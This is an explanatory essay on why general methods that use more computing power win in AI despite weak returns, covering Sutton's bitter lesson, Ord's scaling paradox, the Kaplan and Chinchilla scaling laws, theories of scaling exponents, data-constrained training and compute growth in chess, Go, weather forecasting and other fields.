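# Diminishing returns to training compute: why more computing power wins in AI although each increase buys little

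## The two claims about computing power

Diminishing returns to training compute means that each extra unit of computing power used to train an AI model improves the model less than the previous unit did. The effect is strong enough that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have sometimes needed dozens of times the computing power of their predecessors to become noticeably better. Yet in one field of AI after another, general methods that could use ever more computing power have beaten methods that relied on human expertise. Both findings have good evidence behind them, but it seems odd that relying on more computing power has worked so well when each increase improves models so little.

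*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.) According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year.

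Most of those operations usually go into *pre-training*, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The *loss* is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. Later stages turn the text predictor into something people can use.

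### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay barely more than a page long. Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. He argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation end up the most effective, "and by a large margin", and supports this with four examples from that research.

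The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible continuations of the game. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that drew on human understanding of chess, and Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers". They said that brute force may have won this time, but it was not a general strategy, and people didn't play that way. Go followed a similar pattern about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or the special features of the game, and all of it proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Go programs also needed to learn by self-play, playing against themselves and using the results to learn how good a position is.

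The speech example comes from a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that did much more computation, and the statistical entrants won. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, later did even better with less human knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or features that researchers had designed by hand. Modern networks keep little of that beyond convolution (running the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances, and they perform much better.

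Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Researchers build what they know into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, the gains flatten out and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning.

That claim compares methods with one another over years. Expertise can still win in any given year, as Sutton says. On his account, the ranking eventually flips because computation gets cheaper. He sees Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip of a given cost can do, as one case of a wider exponential fall in the cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively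 more computation becomes available. The price has kept falling since he wrote. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023.

Sutton gives no figure in any of his four histories for how much better a system became when its compute grew tenfold or a thousandfold. He writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", meaning that they keep improving as computation grows. A method that improved only slightly with every doubling would fit that description, and with enough doublings it would still beat a rival that had stopped improving. He also doesn't discuss large language models, which were only starting to attract attention in March 2019, and he has since doubted that they are a clear example of his lesson.

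### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how much AI models improve as training compute increases. His plainest example is OpenAI's GPT series of language models. By his figures, GPT-2 took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Each new model used about 70 times the compute of the one before and was perceptibly better. Ord's response is, roughly, that people who put in 70 times the resources would expect a visible improvement in any other area of life. If a project kept needing increases that large for each visible gain, they would normally conclude that it was going badly.

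These figures are estimates, and the one for GPT-2 looks high. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, puts GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of Ord's number. By that estimate, compute grew about 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, while the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 stays close to 70-fold. If anything, the correction strengthens Ord's point. So does the improvement in training methods over the same years, which he acknowledges, because it means that added compute doesn't account for all of the progress from one model to the next.

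The regular increases in compute between GPT models end at GPT-4, though. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues think GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although it beats that model on a range of tests. Something similar seems true of Anthropic's Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a company statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training stages. Since 2023, a new model's name has therefore been a poor guide to its compute, and Ord's 70-fold steps describe only the models up to GPT-4.

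Ord also cites a chart that OpenAI published when it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The chart shows the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students. Accuracy rises in a straight line as compute grows, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor. Steady gains in accuracy therefore require exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take this as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the current approach. Ord notes that it is typical of brute force, which means trying every possible answer one by one. The chess researchers of 1997 had also used the phrase "brute force" for the program that beat them.

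Ord has since repeated the point, writing in an exchange with readers that "there are steady gains, but they are coming from exponentially increasing inputs" (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*).

Others have been impressed by the same models. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* stressed that GPT-3's vast increase in size over GPT-2 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns", as many had expected it to. Branwen and Ord disagree less than their wording suggests, because Branwen was comparing GPT-3 with a widespread expectation that bigger models would stop getting better, while Ord is comparing it with the computing power it required.

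### How weak the returns are

"Diminishing returns" can mean that extra input helps slightly less each time or that it hardly helps at all, so the shape of the curve matters. In a *power law*, y = k·xᵃ, multiplying the input x by a fixed factor always multiplies the output y by another fixed factor. Here k is a constant and the power a is the *scaling exponent*. When the input grows by 1%, the output changes by about a%, so an exponent of 0.5 means a change of about half a percent. With *logarithmic returns*, y = k + b·log x, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the output.

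The table compares four cases. The logarithmic case assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power adds one point on whatever scale is in use.

| Input grows | Proportional (exponent 1) | Square root (exponent 1/2) | 1/20th power (exponent 0.05) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times the output | 3.2 times | 1.12 times | 1 point more |
| 100 times | 100 times | 10 times | 1.26 times | 2 points more |
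| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 32 times | 1.41 times | 3 points more |

Returns that grow with the square root of investment are already diminishing, though most people would happily invest on those terms. The 1/20th power gives much smaller returns. Ord gets this exponent from measurements that OpenAI published in 2020, defining accuracy as one divided by the loss. At that exponent, 70 times the compute raises accuracy by about 24%, which is the same as lowering the loss by about 19%.

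The decline is starker for the next unit of compute than for the total. After a thousandfold increase, one more unit adds about 1/32 of what a unit added at the start if returns follow a square root, about 1/700 if they follow a 1/20th power, and 1/1,000 if they are logarithmic. The last two curves are hard to tell apart across the range in the table, and people often describe both as "exponential inputs for linear gains", but only the logarithmic curve strictly fits that description. Under a power law, each tenfold increase gives a larger absolute gain than the one before, though only slightly larger when the exponent is small.

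All of this depends on which output is measured. Loss, the score on a mathematics contest and the revenue from a product don't necessarily improve together. A 19% cut in loss might be barely noticeable, or it might make a model useful for real work. Ord allows for this, as he thinks measures of AI quality scale very poorly with resources but the effects in the world may scale much better.

### Three questions that get confused

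Sutton asks which method wins. Researchers can answer that by comparing rival methods as compute grows, or by watching a field for a couple of decades. The result ranks the methods but doesn't show how quickly the winner improved, only that it passed the others.

Ord mainly asks how much one more unit of compute adds when the method stays fixed. The answer is a slope, such as the exponents in the table. This slope is harder to measure in practice, because successive models usually also differ in how well they are trained.

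How fast performance rises over time is a further question, and it is the one that most public discussion of AI progress is about. Its answer depends on the slope, but also on how quickly people add compute and how quickly they improve their methods. Ord separates the two explicitly: he finds AI progress impressive as a function of time and unimpressive as a function of resources. If C stands for compute and Y for performance, and everything else stays put, the link is

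dY/dt = (dY/dC) × (dC/dt).

The first factor on the right is the value of one more unit of compute, and the second is how fast compute grows. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) use this split in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* to study five uses of computers, including chess and Go. They find that compute accounts for much or most of the progress, even though linear gains required exponentially more compute.

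The second factor has been very large. Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace a 70-fold increase takes a little under three years. Most of the growth came from higher spending, and a smaller part came from better hardware. This differs from the mechanism Sutton described, in which computation gets cheaper while researchers wait. If budgets stayed flat and chip performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, the same 70-fold increase would take more than ten years.

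Confusing the questions leads to bad inferences. Rapid progress over a few years doesn't show that each unit of compute has a large effect, since developers may just have bought a great deal of it. We can't infer stagnation from a shallow slope without knowing how fast compute will grow. And a method can beat every rival yet gain little from the next tenfold increase in compute. Separating the questions still doesn't explain how Sutton's winning methods overtook systems that started with the advantage of human expertise, which seems hard to do on a slope as shallow as Ord's.

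## How a language model's loss falls with training compute

Ord's shallow slope comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports experiments on small language models at OpenAI. The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text came from web pages shared on Reddit and had about 1.4 tokens per word. The team then measured each model's loss on text that it hadn't seen.

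Loss is measured in *nats*. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and scaling laws use the average over many tokens. A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−3), or about 1 in 20.

### Kaplan's power law

Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of text and in compute, so long as the other factors weren't the bottleneck. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for text. For compute, spent as efficiently as possible, the relation was

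L ∝ C^(−0.050).

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This regularity made the law useful despite its small exponent, because developers could predict the loss of a large training run from small ones. Liu recounts in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's performance from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

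Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually, since even a perfect predictor couldn't always predict the next word. Their equations also conflicted. Under their recipe for allocating compute, the amount of training text grew so slowly that, at some scale, the compute law would predict a lower loss than was possible under the text law. The two laws met at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.7 nats, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that 1.7 nats might be about the lowest loss anyone could reach on that kind of text. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used more than 20 times the compute at which the laws met, so the plain power law has probably already stopped holding.

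### The Chinchilla law

Two years later a team at DeepMind put the floor into the equation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text. Everything above E is the *reducible loss*. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

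They concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's law recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, a little over 3. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. (A later section covers how much compute this change saved.)

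Developers took from this a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises only the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a smaller one on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### The law in terms of compute alone

To compare the Chinchilla law with Kaplan's, we need it in terms of compute alone. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. That gives C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Putting this into the formula, differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives

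a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.

At the best split, then, a 1% larger model and 1% more text reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for the two quantities gives N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)). When we substitute these back, the model term and the text term both shrink as the same power of compute, so

L = E + K·C^(−k), with k = ab/(a+b),

where K is a constant. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, work through this derivation, and Chien-Ping Lu sets out a shorter version in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026).

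The exponent k is always smaller than a and b, and about half their size when they are similar. With the original Chinchilla values, it is 0.155. It is smaller because training compute grows with the product of model size and amount of text. Halving the model term takes roughly 8 times the parameters, and halving the text term takes roughly 11 times the tokens, so halving both takes nearly 90 times the compute.

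The marginal return is the derivative, dL/dC = −kK·C^(−k−1). At any scale, 1% more compute removes about 0.155% of the reducible loss. But after a tenfold increase in compute, one more operation lowers the loss by only about a fourteenth as much as before. Lu also solves the law for the compute needed to reach a target loss L. This compute grows as (L − E)^(−1/k), which goes to infinity as L approaches the floor E.

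### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan's team had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's team found about C^0.50. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference to the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down and had a higher loss than they should have.

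This explanation was mostly wrong, although the law that came with it was right. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) approximately reproduced Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one web dataset, the exponent for the best model size started at 0.84. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of training that had lasted too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Reducing the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run, which Hoffmann's team had thought essential, lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the optimizer's settings for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.50 without any reduction in the learning rate during training.

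Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer mainly through algebra. Kaplan's team hadn't counted the embedding parameters, a table that converts tokens into numbers. That table is negligible in a large model but makes up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left the table out of the parameter count, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. They got an exponent for the best model size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

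They could also explain most of the difference in the loss exponent. When they fitted a power law with no floor to the same simulated models, they got an exponent of about 0.07. Kaplan's team had measured 0.057 before adjusting for the number of examples processed at once, and 0.050 afterwards. So the two laws are largely compatible, because fitting a power law with no floor to small models on the Chinchilla curve gives roughly Kaplan's exponent.

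The Chinchilla formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for text, which raise k from 0.155 to 0.178. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding in the printed paper made the fit worse still. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for the best model, but the corrected one gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used to train Chinchilla.

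Such problems seem fairly common. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's 2025 survey, *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, discusses how the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change the law researchers obtain, and therefore their conclusions.

### Does halving the loss take a million times the compute?

In his Forethought essay, Ord illustrates Kaplan's law with the compute needed to halve the loss from 6 to 3. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The compute required therefore grows as the 20th power of accuracy (one divided by the loss). Ord remarks that computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

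The arithmetic is right, but the answer is sensitive to a small exponent. With Kaplan's unadjusted estimate of 0.057, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute. Halving the loss is also a bigger improvement than it sounds, because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. A drop from 6 to 3 typically raises the probability a model gives the right token from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

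The larger problem is that halving the total loss treats zero as the target. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the Chinchilla law, with its original values, as

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

On this formula, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes only about 2,200 times the compute (though a loss of 6 is well outside the range of Hoffmann's runs), and cutting it from 4 to 2 takes about 500,000 times. A model whose loss is already below 3.4 can never halve it, because the formula's floor is 1.7. Recent large models are all below 3.4, so the million-fold figure doesn't apply to them.

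At 10²⁴ FLOP the formula gives a loss of 1.90, of which 0.20 is reducible. At 10²⁵ FLOP the loss is 1.84, of which 0.14 is reducible. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 3% of the total loss but 30% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, times the compute. Each 70-fold step between GPT models would have cut the reducible loss by about 48%, whereas Kaplan's law gives a 19% cut in total loss for the same step.

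Kaplan and colleagues had themselves suggested measuring from the floor. They imagined adding random tokens to every passage. Nobody can predict random tokens, so this would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making the models any worse at language. The same improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total loss. They wrote that the distance from the "noise floor" would be more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in that distance might represent a significant gain in quality.

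Ord thinks the Chinchilla results, if anything, make the returns to compute look worse. He observes that the best loss for each amount of compute curves on a log-log plot, so each further cut in loss needs more compute than a power law would predict. He is right about total loss. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula has a local exponent of only about 0.017, a third of Kaplan's. The two slopes are equal at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and Chinchilla's is shallower beyond that.

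But a power law with a constant added to it always bends this way. The bend would appear even if every tenfold increase in compute removed the same 30% of the remaining error. The bend means that total loss is nearing a limit, which is different from the method getting worse at learning what is left. There may be some real curvature as well, since Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that small and large models led to different projections and left the question open. Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature, but found that a power law with a floor fit the losses of well-tuned models fairly well.

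Ord's point is weaker but still holds when loss is measured from the floor. If accuracy means one divided by the reducible loss, the compute required grows as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy. That is far below the 20th power but still more than double the powers he calls tractable. Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers it by 0.061 nats, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.043. A later section discusses whether 30% less reducible loss makes a model noticeably more able.

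### How the floor changes the answer

Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it by extending a curve well past their largest models. Small differences in the fit matter more as models improve. The table compares the original Chinchilla formula with the one derived from Besiroglu's corrected values.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit: total loss | Original fit: reducible | Corrected fit: total loss | Corrected fit: reducible |
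|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.29 | 0.59 | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 0.14 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.06 |

At 10²¹ FLOP, within the range of Hoffmann's experiments, the original and corrected formulas agree on total loss to about 0.01 nats. At 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the largest known runs, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.80, below the corrected formula's floor of 1.82, so they can't both hold at that scale. Even the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, about half of the reducible loss that the corrected formula predicts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

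The choice of floor also changes the exponent. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the same measured improvements make up a larger share of it. This is partly why the corrected fit, which has a higher floor, also has a larger k. On that fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, instead of 87 times. Setting the floor at zero gives an exponent close to Kaplan's. A scaling exponent for language models should therefore be quoted with the floor it assumes.

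Pearce and Song point out that the fitted floor can include limitations of the learning method as well as randomness in the text. If it does, a better method could get below it. The floor also depends on the choice of text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so the match between Kaplan's conjectured 1.7 and Hoffmann's 1.69 is probably partly luck.

### Why the exponents are small

Hoffmann and colleagues expected an exponent of around 1/2 for parameters and at best 1/2 for text, based on textbook results for simpler networks and training methods. They measured 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text. If both exponents had been 1/2, k would be 1/4 and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute.

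One popular explanation is that models learn common patterns first, so the patterns left to learn are increasingly rare. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that knowledge and skill come in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that a network learns them in order of how often it needs them. If predicting text requires the nth most common skill with a frequency proportional to n^(−(1+a)), the skills beyond the first n have a total frequency roughly proportional to n^(−a). So if the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameter count N, its reducible loss falls as N^(−a). With a = 0.34, halving the reducible loss requires learning almost 8 times as many skills, and the added skills are rarely needed.

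Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets built to have this structure. For real language models, they sorted the models' predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law that matched the measured exponent. They call this evidence tentative, and it depends on whether the sorting method finds real skills.

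The idea also predicts b, the exponent for text. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, rarer skills need more text, and b = a/(1+a). For a = 0.34, this gives b = 0.25. The original Chinchilla fit is close, at 0.28, but the corrected fit has b = 0.37, slightly larger than a. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes alternatives, including a "Domino" model in which one skill starts to form as another is completed. The Domino model makes the two exponents equal, which fits the published values better, though it isn't meant as a full description of scaling either.

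Another explanation is based on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many examples, so error falls very slowly when d is large. Kaplan and colleagues offer the "very rough interpretation" that an exponent might be one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. Taken literally, their exponent for parameters implies about 13 features, whereas Chinchilla's implies 3. Much of that gap probably comes from whether the formula has a floor, so the numbers are weak evidence about language. A proper test would measure the dimension of text in some other way and then use it to predict the exponent.

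Recent theory has come closer to a test of this kind. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token is to predict given more of the preceding text. Roughly, more training text lets a model detect fainter correlations over longer distances, and so use a longer context. Their formula combines the two measurements to predict the exponent for text, with no free parameters. The predictions closely matched experiments with two types of model on two very different datasets, short children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is the strongest evidence so far that exponents come from the statistics of language, but it covers only cases where the amount of training text is what limits performance, and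 the datasets are small.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) has a similar starting point, Zipf's law, which is the finding that a few words are very common and a great many are rare, with a word's frequency falling as a power of its rank. From this the paper derives how vocabulary grows as a text gets longer, then how the text's total unpredictability grows, and finally a power law for loss. The derivation has to assume that unpredictability grows in step with vocabulary, and the paper doesn't explain why it should.

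Liu disagrees with all of these accounts and argues that the power laws come mainly from the design of the network. A language model has to represent many more concepts than its layers have room for, and their interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The layers mostly reduce error by averaging, which adds a loss proportional to 1/depth. The final step, which turns the network's output into probabilities, makes learning slow down as predictions improve, so another part of the loss falls only as the inverse cube root of training time. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of either, so the first two losses combine into one proportional to N^(−1/3). With the same exponent for the amount of training text, reducible loss falls with compute as C^(−1/6). Halving it would take 64 times the compute, which lies between the original and corrected Chinchilla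 figures.

He tested this on the roughly 200 of Hoffmann's runs with the lowest losses. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for text. The width result is impressive, but the depth exponent has an error of ±0.3, and the text exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. Besiroglu's fit to the same recovered data puts the text exponent above 1/3, so this evidence can't settle the matter.

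The two kinds of theory make different predictions. If the statistics of language set the exponents, the exponents should change with the text. If Liu is right, they should stay about the same for any text with similarly predictable tokens and improve only with a new architecture. He thinks C^(−1/2) might be possible, in which case four times the compute would halve the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues compared ordinary web text with computer code and found that the best model size grew at nearly the same rate on both. But that rate depends only on the ratio of a to b, so both could have changed in proportion without affecting it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It trains models on sequences that start close to real language and are simplified step by step towards cases such as random walks on a network of points, to see how the scaling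 law changes.

### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model never sees the same text twice. This is becoming harder because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 26.5 trillion tokens, and that a run with about 110 times as much compute would use 292 trillion. If a developer can't find more text and only makes the model bigger, the text term stays the same. With 10 trillion tokens, that term is 0.08 nats in the original formula, however large the model is.

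The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues modelled this with a formula in which the first repeat is worth almost as much as new text and later repeats are worth less and less, until further repeats add nothing. In this formula, repetition never does harm.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, find that it can. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for as many as 16 passes over the same text. Then they compared each model's loss with what the Chinchilla law would predict if every repeated token were new. The gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was larger for big models and small datasets. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold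 elsewhere. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1+R))^b + P·R·N/U,

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. Repeats still shrink the text term, but they also add a penalty, and past some point the penalty grows faster than the text term shrinks.

Beyond that point, Lovelace and colleagues' fuller version of the law favors a larger model and fewer passes over the data. In one test, they had 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 passes. Their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and the model trained that way had a loss about 0.14 nats lower.

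Muennighoff's team had given the opposite advice, to use smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff's team had fitted these to Hoffmann's runs instead of their own. With those constants, the formula explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's runs that repeated no data. After refitting, it explained 99%, and the two analyses agreed. So the constants in a scaling law may not carry over from one project to another, even when its form does.

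Training methods also affect how soon repetition does harm. Weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, discourages memorisation. Using ten times the standard amount raised the loss slightly when models saw all their text only once, but cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and standard weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP made the model slightly worse, even though Lovelace and colleagues used their own scaling law to choose the model's size and the number of passes through the text. With strong weight decay, the same doubling lowered the loss by about 0.06 nats.

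Liu is more optimistic about repetition. In his theory, loss depends on the number of training steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, a developer can keep adding steps without adding new text. The overfitting that Lovelace's team measured shows this doesn't hold for small datasets. But their experiments used millions of times less compute than the largest training runs, and they say they can't confirm the fitted exponents hold at that scale.

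## How fast growth in compute offsets weak returns

On the original Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of a language model's reducible loss. How much that slows progress depends on how often developers manage another tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase adds m points of performance, and compute goes through g tenfold increases a year, then compute adds

m × g

points a year. Here g is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 0.30 if compute doubles every year and 1 if compute grows tenfold.

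Performance can improve steadily despite diminishing returns if compute grows by a constant percentage each year. When returns are logarithmic, one more operation adds m/(C ln 10) points, which shrinks as compute C grows. But with this growth, developers add operations at a rate of g·C·ln 10 a year, which rises in proportion to C. When we multiply the two, C cancels, leaving a constant gain of m·g points a year. If developers instead added a fixed number of operations every year, performance would improve only as much between year 10 and year 100 as it had between year 1 and year 10.

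Under the Chinchilla law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year, although the drop in nats gets smaller.

Thompson and colleagues use an economic model in which output equals A·L^α·K^β·IT^γ, where L is labour, K is ordinary capital, IT is computing power and A covers everything else, including better algorithms. Labour and ordinary capital change slowly in the fields they study, so they ignore both. If computing power grows by a factor of e^v a year, it multiplies output by e^(vγ). They write that growth in computing power more than overcomes diminishing returns when this second factor is above 1. Any positive v and γ meet that condition, so the important quantity is the size of the factor.

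National accounts provide another example. Ordinary capital's share of GDP is 27 percentage points larger than that of information technology. But the services that firms get from information technology have grown 7.5 times as fast as those from ordinary capital, so the two contribute almost equally to GDP growth.

### Five uses of computers

Thompson and colleagues estimated m and g for two games and three industries. In each case they collected records of performance and computing power, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

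| Area | Observations | Gain from ten times the compute | Tenfold increases in compute a year | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 0.14 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 0.29 | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 0.18 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.39 | 87% |
| Oil drilling at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.23 | 85% |

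The chess data run from a 1957 program by Alex Bernstein to the 2019 world computer championship. Computing power here means the number of positions a program examines per second. Strength is the program's Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 242 points higher should score about 80%, counting draws as half a win.

Elo measures the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so a steady gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent quadruple each time. The odds therefore grow as roughly the 0.6 power of compute, which is faster than the square root. This is why the same results look poor in Elo points but quite healthy in odds.

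Thompson and colleagues worked out the ratings of Go programs from games against people of known rank, allowing for handicap stones. Their analysis starts in 1990 because few records of early programs' computing power survive.

The average error of three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by about a third of a degree, both for these forecasts and for those four to seven days ahead. Compute explained less of the variation at the longer range, down to 73% at seven days.

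There is much less evidence for protein folding. The scores come from a regular contest in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, with 100 for a perfect match. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest but could extract a compute figure for only five systems. One of these was DeepMind's first AlphaFold, for which they assumed four times the compute of a similar program. The yearly growth rate in the table, 0.39, has a standard error of 0.51, so we can learn almost nothing from it.

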